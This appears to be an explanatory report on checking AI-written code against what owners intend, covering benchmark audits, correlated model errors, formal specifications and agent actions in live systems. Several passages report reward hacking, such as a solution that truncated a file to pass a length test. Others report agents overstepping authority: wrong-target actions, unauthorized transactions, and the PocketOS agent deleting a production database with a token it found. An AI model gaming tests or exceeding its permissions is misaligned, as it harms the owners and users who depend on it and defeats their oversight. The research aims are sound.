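OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it as well. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the company estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and it withdraws the recommendation. It explains that developers write the tests used in these tasks to validate one specific change, so the tests may reject other good solutions. An agent that writes tests after finishing its code is also validating one specific change, so its tests may have a similar flaw, although neither audit measured tests written by agents.

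Tests can also ask for too little. *TestJack* examined 4,487 solutions by models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, all of which had passed the tests of one of five benchmarks. The audit of each solution works as follows:

1. An auditing agent splits the request into separate requirements and looks for any that the solution may violate.
2. It writes a test for each suspected violation.
3. It runs the test on the benchmark's reference solution. If that fails, the expected result is probably wrong, so the agent can't use the test as it stands.
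4. It runs the test on the solution under audit.
5. If that solution fails, a second agent checks that the request really calls for the behaviour.

The audit found that 1,545 solutions (34.4%) violated a requirement. The share was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 43.5% on DeepSWE, whose makers wrote new tests to avoid this problem.

These violations include ordinary bugs and reward hacking as well as misreadings. One solution failed when a program assigned a list to itself in reverse order, a case its author had overlooked. Another made a compressed file unusable by cutting it short to pass a test that compared only lengths.

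TestJack takes each requirement from the request, then uses the reference solution to check the expected result. Checking against the solution can catch a tester's misreading of the request, and starting from the request helps keep the tests from requiring incidental details of the solution, such as the exact wording of an error message. An owner who asks for something new has no reference solution, so the owner has to judge the expected results.

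The results also support letting a tester see the code. In a scaled-down version of the method, tests written before the auditing agent saw any solutions caught only 13.4% of the violations found by the full audit. When the agent could also examine a few solutions, that rose to 72.4%. The code helps a tester decide which inputs to try, but the expected results should still come from the request.

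However, the full audit confirmed only 49.2% of the cheaper version's rejections, mainly because many requests were vague. A rival method that takes expected results from the reference solution did about as well, at 50.4%, so this comparison doesn't show that tests written from the request are more accurate.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Knight and Leveson's experiment is the best-known test of whether people who work separately make different mistakes. They were studying N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program, all the versions run together, and the majority answer is used. Some of its supporters also proposed an easy way to test software by running two versions on many inputs and assuming that the output was right whenever the versions agreed. An owner who has a second agent write the tests relies on the same assumption.

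Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. They were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. Six programs never failed, and each of the others gave the right results more than 99% of the time.

Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, compared with about 126 expected if the failures had been independent. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed. About half of the faults the researchers found involved more than one program, and the common faults in their preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities. The most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as other participants.

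One shared fault involved three points in a straight line. The angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, depending on which point is the corner, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case.

Knight and Leveson had revised their specification after an earlier experiment, and in their opinion none of the common faults in this one came from ambiguity. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless cites ambiguous specifications as one reason for the shared failures. Knight and Leveson's result is therefore a precedent for shared errors in general, and people who work from a vague request have a further reason to make the same mistakes.

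Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 preliminary tests. In a million further tests, two or more of these programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the programs had failed independently.

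The most common fault was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can hold them if they form an obtuse triangle. The condition was difficult but clearly specified, so this fault is an execution error. Another fault came from an ambiguity in the specification, which allowed two ways to compare angles that gave different answers in borderline cases.

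Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of this drop came from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the average for a single program would have been about 173.

### How often language models make the same mistake

Nogueira and colleagues studied a wider range of tasks. They had 12 models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku, write programs for 224 contest problems in five languages. On typical inputs, about 66% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than they would by chance. On inputs at the limits of what a problem allowed, 72% of pairs did.

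Using a different model helped more than changing the prompt. When five programs from different models voted, average reliability rose from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given. Five programs from the same model achieved only 24% of the possible improvement. Asking for unconventional solutions made almost no difference. The problems had precise specifications, so the results are better evidence about shared bugs than about shared misreadings.

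Comparing two models' answers can reveal a problem even when both are wrong, as long as their wrong answers differ. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often this happens on multiple-choice questions. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If an owner uses the two best models available, their errors may therefore be less independent than the owner would expect from models with different makers.

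Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to mark the others. The marking model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it counted a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. An AI code reviewer could likewise approve code based on a misreading if it had misread the request in the same way.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. It puts the typical correlation between human forecasters' errors at 0.1 to 0.3.

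For misreadings, the results of *DevIntent* imply a correlation of roughly 0.8 between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 in which shortened requests they got wrong. That is probably too high for ordinary requests, because some of the hidden requirements were impossible to guess, so both models were bound to fail.

### What a correlated tester catches

Suppose one agent writes the code and another writes the tests from the original request. Let *p* be the probability that the coder misreads a request, *q* the probability that the tester does, and *ρ* the correlation between these two events. The probability that both misread the same request is

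*pq* + *ρ*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

If the coder and the tester each misread 10% of requests and the correlation is 0.6, the probability that both misread a request is 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.064. In 1,000 requests, the coder misreads 100. The tester also misreads 64 of them and catches the other 36. The tester alone misreads another 36 requests, and on these the tests reject correct work. The tester catches 36% of the coder's misreadings, compared with 90% if there were no correlation.

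| Expected number in 1,000 requests | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.6 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither misreads | 810 | 837 | 864 | 891 |
| Only the coder misreads, and a test fails | 90 | 63 | 36 | 9 |
| Only the tester misreads, and a test fails | 90 | 63 | 36 | 9 |
| Both misread, and the tests pass | 10 | 37 | 64 | 91 |
| Misreadings as a share of work that passes | 1.2% | 4.2% | 6.9% | 9.3% |

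A failed test shows that the coding agent and the testing agent disagree, but not which one is wrong. If they misread equally often, half of the failed tests are false alarms, and a coding agent that changes its code until the test passes will introduce a misreading about as often as it removes one. It should show the owner the disputed case instead.

The calculation makes three assumptions:

- Code and tests contain no bugs, so each follows its author's reading exactly.
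- The tests always include a discriminating input. If only half of the test suites did, the tester would catch 18% of misreadings instead of 36%.
- When both agents misread a request, they misread it in the same way. If they did so only 60% of the time, like the models answering multiple-choice questions, their different misreadings would also make tests fail, and the tester would catch about 62%. For a request with only two plausible readings, like the late fee, the assumption is safe.

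The 0.6 is an assumption, and an average can hide large differences. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, 21 programs failed at least once, forming 210 pairs. The two programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 121 pairs, and their failures were not positively correlated in 56. These figures describe failures within one task, whereas *ρ* describes misreadings across many requests. But a second agent may likewise be almost useless for some requests and very good for others.

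A tester who knows the intent changes the result far more than another model does. If the owner writes the tests and gets 1% of them wrong, with errors independent of the agent's, the tests catch 99% of misreadings and raise false alarms on 0.9% of requests.

### Human review of work that passed its tests

A person can also review the finished code. In August 2025 METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, compared test results with its own reviews of code written by an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the tests that the projects' developers had written. METR reviewed 15 of the attempts and judged that none was ready to merge into the project without changes.

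Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests. Here is what METR found wrong with them:

| Fault | Solutions with the fault, out of 4 |
|---|---|
| The agent did not write enough tests of its own | 4 |
| Missing or incorrect documentation | 3 |
| Formatting and similar problems | 3 |
| Other poor code quality | 2 |
| Missing or incorrect core function | 1 |

Most of the complaints were therefore about quality. Project standards may be part of what the owner wants, but an agent can ignore them without misunderstanding the task.

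A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, followed in March 2026. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests. They also reviewed human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. After adjusting for the 68% approval rate, METR concluded that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. All five models date from 2025 or earlier and, unlike human developers, had no chance to respond to comments.

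The maintainers gave each rejection a main reason, such as poor code quality, damage to other code, or failure of the core function. The last category includes both changes that don't solve the reported problem and changes that contain bugs, so the results don't show how many rejected changes came from misreadings. Reviewers could separate the two by recording whether the agent misunderstood the request or made a mistake in carrying it out.

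Human review can also be inconsistent. Reviewers approved only 68% of those changes, even though the projects had already accepted all of them. Some rejections of AI-written work will likewise reflect one reviewer's taste.

### What a reviewer needs besides the code

In an O'Reilly article on AI-driven development, a developer describes asking Claude Code for an app that would show when to leave home for the bus. The app correctly predicted the next bus, but the bus was going in the opposite direction because the agent had used the wrong stop's identification number. A reviewer with only the code would have seen a valid stop number, and would have needed to know where the developer wanted to go to notice the error.

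For the late fee, a reviewer should have:

- the owner's original request and later answers, not just the agent's summary of them
- the purpose of the rule, which is to give customers 30 days' grace after payment is due
- what must never happen, such as charging a customer during those 30 days
- the payment terms on the invoices and any contracts with special terms.

The reviewer should use these to work out the fee on a few dates before opening the code or reading the agent's explanation. Otherwise the reviewer can easily follow the agent's reasoning and accept its assumption about the start date. The engineers who audited SWE-bench Pro for OpenAI similarly formed their own view of each task before they looked at the automated analysis.

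An AI reviewer needs the same information. The O'Reilly article describes how a review tool built by its author found a fault in Gson, a Google library that reads JSON data. Gson was supposed to reject data that used the same name twice, but it allowed this if the first value was empty. Users' bug reports, some dating from 2016, helped the tool work out what the library was supposed to do, and Google accepted the fix.

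The tool may also copy a misreading from the code into its requirements, because it first lists what the code appears to guarantee and then combines that list with the documentation to produce them. If an owner gave it the late-fee code and little else, it could list "the fee starts 30 days after the issue date" as a requirement and find that the code meets it. The reviewer should therefore trace each requirement back to something the owner said or approved.

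According to the article, reviewers who look only at the code cannot see about half of all security defects. That estimate comes mainly from a 2006 book and studies of older analysis tools, so it does not measure what AI reviewers miss.

### What property-based tests add

An ordinary test gives one input and the expected result. A property-based test states a rule that should hold for every input, and a program tries to break it with many random inputs. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* gives the example of a sorting function. The test checks that no item in any sorted list is larger than the next one, rather than checking only that 1, 3, 2 becomes 1, 2, 3. This can expose cases that both the developer and the model missed.

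Testing many random inputs helps catch a misreading mainly by raising the chance that at least one input gives different results under the two readings. For the invoice issued on 1 March, the two readings of the late-fee request differ on only 30 days of the following year. One random date from that year has an 8% chance of being one of those days. The chance of including at least one of them rises to 82% with 20 random dates and to over 99.9% with 100.

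The rule still has to come from the right reading. If the owner writes "there is never a fee until more than 30 days after the due date", a program that counts from the issue date will almost certainly fail when tested on random dates. But if the agent writes the rule from its own misreading, testing on random dates won't expose the error.

A correct rule may also be too weak. Like the two-line specification that Lahiri describes, the sorting rule accepts a function that always returns an empty list, so it needs a second rule requiring the output to contain the same items as the input. Similarly, the rule "the fee is either zero or 2% of the invoice" would catch the mistyped rate but not the wrong start date, because it is true under both readings of the late-fee request. Before relying on a rule, the owner can ask the agent for a program that satisfies it but still does something unacceptable.

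## What formal proofs settle and what they leave open

A property-based test tries a rule on many random inputs. A formal proof shows that a program follows the rule on every input, including the ones nobody would think to test. For the late fee, the rule might have two parts:

- Up to 30 days after the due date, the fee is zero.
- After that, the fee on an unpaid invoice is 2% of its amount.

Somebody first has to write the rule in a formal language. In Dafny, a programming language, the rule is written alongside the code, and a solver tries to prove that the code always satisfies it. In Lean, a proof assistant, a person or an AI writes the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step.

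### What a proof rules out

If the checker accepts the proof, the program has no execution errors against that rule. A program with the 0.2 rate has no such proof, because it breaks the second part. Attempting a proof can also expose faults that only a few inputs trigger. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) describes a program meant to find a root of a polynomial by repeatedly improving a guess. On *x*³ − 2*x* + 2, the guess can alternate between 0 and 1 forever. An AI agent discovered this while trying to prove the program correct.

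The guarantee covers only the cases that the environment model includes. It may not hold when a bank transfer is slow or when two copies of the billing program run at once.

A reader also has to know what the checker assumed without proof. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a short, bogus proof that Lean 4.33.1 accepted. The proof exploited a function whose compiled code disagreed with its logical definition. Lean's kernel was not at fault. Lean's list of the axioms behind the proof includes an extra one that assumes the compiler is correct, so anyone who reads the list can spot the problem.

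A formal proof doesn't help if the rule itself is wrong. Suppose the agent writes "issue date" in the rule where the owner meant "due date". The proof succeeds, and customers pay a month early. In the earlier calculation, replacing the agent's tests with a proof of the agent's own rule would cut the risk of a bug from 2.4% to zero and leave the risk of a misreading at about 9.5%.

### A rule that an empty list satisfies

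A rule can also be correct but too weak, like the two-line specification for common elements that expert reviewers rated "strong". Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, works through it. The task was to find the elements that two arrays share, and GPT-4 wrote this specification in Dafny:

1. If a number is in the result, it is in both arrays.
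2. No number appears in the result twice.

For the arrays [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the result should contain 4 and 5. The first line keeps wrong numbers out of the result but doesn't require the right ones to be there. Changing `==>` to `<==>` in Dafny fixes this by requiring that a number be in the result if and only if it is in both arrays.

| Result | One-way specification | Two-way specification |
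|---|---|---|
| [4, 5] | Accepts | Accepts |
| [5, 4] | Accepts | Accepts |
| [6] | Rejects | Rejects |
| [4] | Accepts | Rejects |
| Empty list | Accepts | Rejects |

The empty list satisfies the one-way version because it contains no numbers that could break the rule. Logicians call this vacuous truth. A statement of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so "every number in an empty list is prime" is also true.

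Vacuous truth makes a specification too easy to satisfy, while writing "and" where "if" belongs can make it impossible to satisfy. "If the invoice is unpaid, the fee follows the rule" is a sensible requirement, but no program can meet "The invoice is unpaid and the fee follows the rule" for an invoice that the customer has paid.

### Soundness and completeness

Lahiri's method measures both kinds of fault by testing the specification before any program exists. Let *φ*(*x*, *y*) be a specification that accepts or rejects output *y* for input *x*, and let *T* be a set of tests, each with an input *i* and a correct output *o*.

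- The specification is sound for *T* if *φ*(*i*, *o*) is true for every test, so that it never rejects a correct result.
- To measure completeness, a tool changes each correct output into several wrong ones. Completeness is the share of these wrong outputs that the specification rejects.

These meanings are the reverse of those in Barr and colleagues' survey of test oracles, where a sound oracle accepts only correct results.

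Lahiri's tool makes up to five changes per test, such as dropping an element or adding a random number. A program verifier then checks whether the specification allows the changed output. In the common-elements example, the specification ruled out [6] but allowed [4] and [5], and it scored 0.6.

The late fee example shows what these measures depend on. The agent and the owner each have two tests, one for 10 April and one for 10 May. The agent's tests expect a $20 fee on both dates, while the owner's expect $0 on 10 April and $20 on 10 May. In each test, the expected fee is changed in turn to $1, $7, $19, $200, and whichever of $0 and $20 that test treats as wrong.

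| Specification | Scored with the agent's tests | Scored with the owner's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Any fee is acceptable | Sound, completeness 0 | Sound, completeness 0 |
| The fee is zero or 2% | Sound, completeness 0.8 | Sound, completeness 0.8 |
| The exact fee, counting from the issue date | Sound, completeness 1 | Not sound |
| The exact fee, counting from the due date | Not sound | Sound, completeness 1 |

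The specification based on the misreading gets a perfect score on the agent's tests, and the correct one fails them. The measures compare a specification with expected results, so somebody still has to know what those results should be.

A perfect score also means little if no test input separates the possible readings of the request. None of the three tests for common elements uses an array with a repeated number, so a program could pass them all whether it returns [2] or [2, 2] for [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3]. In an example session with TiCoder, the system that asks users to judge tests, the user rejects [2, 2], but another user might have accepted it.

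Lahiri's tool could check 64 of 153 specifications, and its scores agreed with the human ratings for most of them. It found that at least three specifications rated "strong" were too weak. The tests can also be wrong. In three other tasks, a specification rated "strong" failed the soundness check because someone had copied a test incorrectly. One of these tests gave the cube of 5 as 25.

The method did catch a misreading. One task was to remove every number that occurs more than once, but GPT-4 wrote a specification that kept one copy of each. The specification failed the soundness check because the expected results came from the benchmark, not from GPT-4.

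*Beyond Postconditions* (2025) instead uses a verifier to check a specification against a reference program on all inputs, then measures completeness with buggy versions of that program. The check no longer depends on a few tests, but it requires a correct program from the start, which an owner asking for something new doesn't have.

### Eighty flawed specifications

Writing good formal specifications is hard even for people who do it carefully. CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 short programming tasks, each with a plain-language description and a reference specification that a person wrote in Lean. Sosso and colleagues audited it and found arguable errors in 80 of the reference specifications.

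The researchers used three agents, running on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. Each agent wrote its own specification from the description, then tried to prove it equivalent to the reference. If it could not, it had to argue either that one of the two contradicted the description or that both were defensible. The researchers based their total on Claude's runs, inspected its arguments, and then sent every finding to the benchmark's authors, who accepted them all. The other two agents' verdicts did not count towards the total, but between them these agents judged the reference wrong in 77 of the 81 flawed entries, which include one whose fault lay in a helper function.

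| Errors in the specification | Specifications |
|---|---|
| Encoding errors only | 46 |
| Errors of meaning only | 32 |
| Both | 2 |
| Total | 80 |

Encoding errors, which affected 48 specifications, come from the way Lean works. In 15 of them, the author confused "and" with "if", and missing brackets changed the meaning of 12. Others involved whole-number subtraction, which stops at zero in Lean, so 3 − 5 gives 0.

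Errors of meaning affected 34 specifications. The audit found that 21 of these departed from the description as a whole, and the rest had a missing or unnecessary condition. One of the 21 sorted numbers by their binary digits when the task was to sort them by how many of those digits are ones, which looks like a misreading. Another picked the smallest prime number instead of the largest because an inequality pointed the wrong way, which is more likely a slip. The number of misreadings is therefore probably below 21.

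The cause of an error in a specification makes no difference to anyone who relies on that specification. If the author makes a slip while writing it, the slip is an execution error by the author, but it becomes a specification error in every program proved against that specification.

Which cases belong in the 80 is also a matter of judgement. One task was to swap the case of each letter, but the reference required only that each output letter have the opposite case from the input letter, so it would accept "XXXXX" for "hello". Sosso and colleagues count this as an error, although elsewhere in the paper they call it an uncommon but defensible reading.

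The agents then wrote programs and tried to prove them correct against the references. Claude succeeded on 104 tasks, but in 34 of these the reference was flawed. The proofs don't show that those programs do what the description asks, though some may, since a good program can satisfy a weak specification.

Failed proofs were more useful for finding errors, because no program can satisfy an impossible specification. Specifications that were too weak tended to go undetected. Claude proved a program correct for 13 of the 17 entries with such specifications, compared with 21 of the other 64 flawed entries. This comparison is only exploratory, because the researchers inferred which specifications were too weak from the type of error.

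### Comparing two specifications

Comparing specifications exposed more errors than trying to prove programs correct. Claude flagged the reference specification as wrong in 79 entries when it compared specifications, and in 44 when it attempted proofs. An earlier study that tested CLEVER's specifications with random inputs found only 18 defective entries.

When two specifications differ, either at least one is wrong or the description allows more than one reading. In 13 entries of CLEVER, the audit judged the reference sound, but none of Claude's specifications matched it. Two of these tasks involved filtering a list, and the specifications differed on whether the remaining items had to stay in their original order. In another, the reference accepted an approximate root of a polynomial, while Claude's specifications required an exact one. Only the person who wants the program can settle such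 differences.

Asking for more specifications did not help much. Claude wrote up to four alternative readings for each unmatched task, which raised the number of entries it matched at least once from 61 to 65 of the 80 with sound references.

Agreement can also mislead, even when a machine has proved it. Seven runs ended with a proof that the agent's specification was equivalent to a flawed reference or to one that relied on the faulty helper. In three, the agent had made the same mistake as the reference. In two, both specifications used the faulty helper. The last two proofs were vacuous. CLEVER treats specifications *P* and *Q* as equivalent if, for every program *f*,

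(∀*x* *P*(*f*, *x*)) ↔ (∀*x* *Q*(*f*, *x*)).

If no program can satisfy either specification, both sides of the formula are false for every *f*, so the formula is true. Two impossible specifications therefore count as equivalent even if they describe different tasks. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the specifications input by input, or requiring a working program for each.

Equivalence can also be hard to prove. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) reports very low success rates for complex specifications, even with the best models. In the CLEVER audit, though, the proofs were rarely the obstacle, probably because the tasks were short.

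### Correct proofs of the wrong theorem

Mathematicians face the same problem when a computer checks a proof. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a version that looks right but uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, this version is false. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, though it would not accept a proof of it.

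This mistake would be noticed because the proof would fail. A misstatement that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical results, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of these does not state the paper's main theorem at all. One paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that dates from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the code compiled could easily assume that Lean had checked the main result.

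Anthropic had an easier job with its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem because the theorem is short to state. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote a one-line statement of the goal, and Claude agents wrote the other 13 million or so lines. The team then checked the statement in two ways. They used their theorem to derive the version already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, whose definitions human experts have checked. They also confirmed with a separate tool that the theorem matched a reference file that uses only Mathlib. Two independent kernels checked the proof itself.

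The agents also wrote thousands of intermediate statements, some of them false. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma after arguing that a certain case was fine, and another calculated that case and found a counterexample. Such an error wastes effort, but it can't weaken the final theorem, because its one-line statement doesn't depend on any of the agents' definitions.

The classification of finite simple groups is much harder to state. A group is a collection of symmetries, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem sorts them into 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom, 2026) describes how Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents, which wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The work was very effective at finding faulty arguments, uncovering 34 noteworthy problems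 in the published record.

But the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, and thinks the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom's code proves it.

A proof that every finite simple group is on a given list is evidence that the list's definitions leave no group out, but it doesn't rule out definitions that are too broad. If a wrong definition had left out a simple group, the theorem would be false and the proof would have failed. A definition that was too broad would only make the theorem easier to prove, and a list that included "any finite simple group" would make it trivial.

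A second set of definitions could help to rule this out. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) constructs eight of the families and 15 of the sporadic groups, and proves their sizes and simplicity. A proof that these groups match Axiom's definitions would be good evidence for both sets of definitions, though 11 sporadic groups would remain unchecked.

Lean's developers anticipated the problem. In an online discussion of how to state the classification of finite simple groups (Carneiro and Commelin, 2024), Commelin wanted people to write the statement by hand even if AI supplied the proof. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) had already done this in an earlier version of Lean, leaving out the proofs.

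### Does formalizing intent only move the problem?

Lahiri argues that turning what users want into checkable specifications is the main challenge for reliable AI-written software. People increasingly accept code they have not read, so something other than human review has to check that it does what they want. Lahiri says the level of specification should depend on the project, ranging from a few tests to a full proof. In one experiment, conditions that language models wrote from plain-language descriptions caught about one in eight of the real bugs in a large collection of Java projects.

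One objection to formal proofs is that they only move the problem, because someone still has to translate the intent into a specification. An agent that misreads the request will formalize its misreading. The CLEVER audit strongly supports this objection, since half of the specifications were flawed even though people wrote them and the tasks were short. Lahiri accepts that only the user can finally say whether a specification is right.

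Moving the problem is worthwhile if it ends up somewhere easier to inspect. How much easier varies a great deal:

| What somebody proves | What a person has to check | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | One line, using well-tested definitions | 13 million lines |
| The classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines of new definitions | 43.1 million lines |
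| The whole late-fee rule | Two sentences | A few lines of code |
| No fee in the first 30 days after the due date | One sentence | Every part of the program that can add a fee |

A specification is easier to check than code when the result is simple to describe but complicated to achieve, and when the specification relies on definitions that people already trust. Sorting a list meets both conditions, but a business rule often doesn't. The full late-fee rule is about as long as the code that implements it, so an owner who proves the code correct still has about as much text to check. The proof does rule out slips such as the mistyped rate, but a few good tests would do that with less work.

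The sentence in the last row of the table is a better use of a proof. It leaves most of the billing system unspecified, but it rules out the harm the owner cares about most, wherever in the program that harm might arise. The owner can also judge the sentence without knowing how the program works.

The owner has to judge the formal version, though, not just an English summary. The encoding errors in CLEVER show how easily the two can differ. Someone who can't read Lean or Dafny can test the rule as Lahiri's tool does, by having the agent run the verifier on particular results. If the formal rule allows a $20 fee on 10 April, it doesn't match what the owner meant.

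## Checking actions and results in live systems

Tests and proofs check a program before anyone relies on it, but many agents act directly on systems that people are already using. They delete old branches (parallel copies of a project's code), roll back faulty releases or change the route that traffic takes to a website. If an agent misreads one of these requests, the damage happens as soon as it acts. Code written from a misread request can also pass every check before release and cause harm only once customers use it. Both cases require checks on the live system.

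### Vague instructions for real operations

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested how agents handle vague instructions for this work. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 families of tasks, such as deleting stale branches or rolling back a release. Each family draws on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool. The researchers wrote one explicit instruction per family and then varied it in three ways:

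- **Intent** has four levels, from a fully stated action to one with little context.
- **Target** has four levels, from a unique name to a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several objects.
- **Blast radius**, the reach of a possible mistake, has two levels. The action affects either a contained system or a shared one where the damage would spread and be permanent.

That makes 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task and 2,208 prompts in all. The environment and the correct action stay the same across the 32 versions, so any difference in behaviour comes from the wording.

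The agents worked in isolated containers and needed no approval for their commands. After each run, a program compared the system's state before and after, and checked the changes against lists of the objects the agent should change and those it should leave alone. A run was a safe success if the agent did the intended thing to the intended object and nothing more. It crossed a boundary if the agent acted on the wrong target or did more than necessary.

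| Agent and model | Safe success | Crossed a boundary | Asked a question | Boundary crossings as a share of runs with an action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% | 58% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% | 56% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% | 56% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% | 56% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% | 68% |

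In the abstract, Ji and colleagues report the last column as 55.8–67.8% of runs but omit that this covers only runs in which the agent acted. As a share of all runs, the range is 27.0–46.3%. Their "under-completion" rate must also contain an error, because by their definitions it should add up to 100% with the second and third columns, but the total is at least 115% for every agent.

A vague target did the most harm. The next table covers only runs in which the agent acted.

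| What the researchers varied | Safe success, from clearest to vaguest | Wrong target, from clearest to vaguest |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 67.9% to 8.6% | 9.6% to 75.1% |
| Intent | 50.9% to 29.4% | 31.9% to 50.4% |
| Blast radius (contained to shared) | 42.4% to 43.0% | 37.3% to 37.6% |

With the vaguest targets, agents still acted in 59.5% of runs, so only about 5% of those runs ended in a safe success. The size of the possible damage barely affected how often they acted, which was 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared ones. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives an agent an obvious question to ask ("Which branch?"), whereas danger alone doesn't.

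How often agents did more than necessary also depended on the kind of system. They did so in 14.4–37.6% of runs on tasks that changed a single object, such as an issue or a file. The rate rose to 59.8% for deployment and traffic, and 77.2% for infrastructure, where one shared setting can affect many services.

These rates come from a stress test and don't predict how often agents cause accidents at work. The researchers generated 31 of the 32 versions by substituting phrases, turned off all approvals and accepted only one safe action per task. Two of the three models were also the small versions in their families.

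### Newer models and stricter permissions

Larger and newer models do better on similar problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in workplace applications such as email and project management. OpenAI gave the agents ambiguous instructions and resources that were easy to confuse. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the model when it must pause for the user's approval.

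| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | Sol with the policy | GPT-6 Astra | Astra with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy more than halved Sol's overall rate but made little difference to Astra's. The tasks differ from those in UnderSpecBench, so the two sets of rates aren't comparable. OpenAI also found that Astra still sometimes overreaches in engineering work, for example by using privileged access without clear approval.

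The software around the model can matter as much as the model. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran about 7,500 trials of harmless requests, such as tidying a folder that also held the only copy of some production passwords. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went beyond the request in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the agent product it ran in. OpenHands, which was set to ask before continuing, had the lowest rates. However, the scoring ignored whether the agent finished the task, so an agent that stopped to ask and got no further would still score well.

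Stating in the prompt what the agent was allowed to do also helped. In matched scenarios, Claude Code exceeded its authority 17.1% of the time without this statement and never with it.

### The PocketOS deletion

The best-known case happened on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, at PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage reservations and payments. Its founder, Crane, gives a first-hand account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider.

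The agent searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, without realizing that it could also delete data. The agent sent a single command, which Railway's system ran without asking for confirmation. Within nine seconds the production database was gone, and the backups seemed to be gone too. The next day, customers arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, reports that the outage lasted more than 30 hours and that Crane confirmed on the Monday that the data had been restored.

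This was an overreach, because nobody had asked or authorized the agent to delete anything. The agent also acted on a false belief about its environment, which is a model gap in the two-gap framework. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

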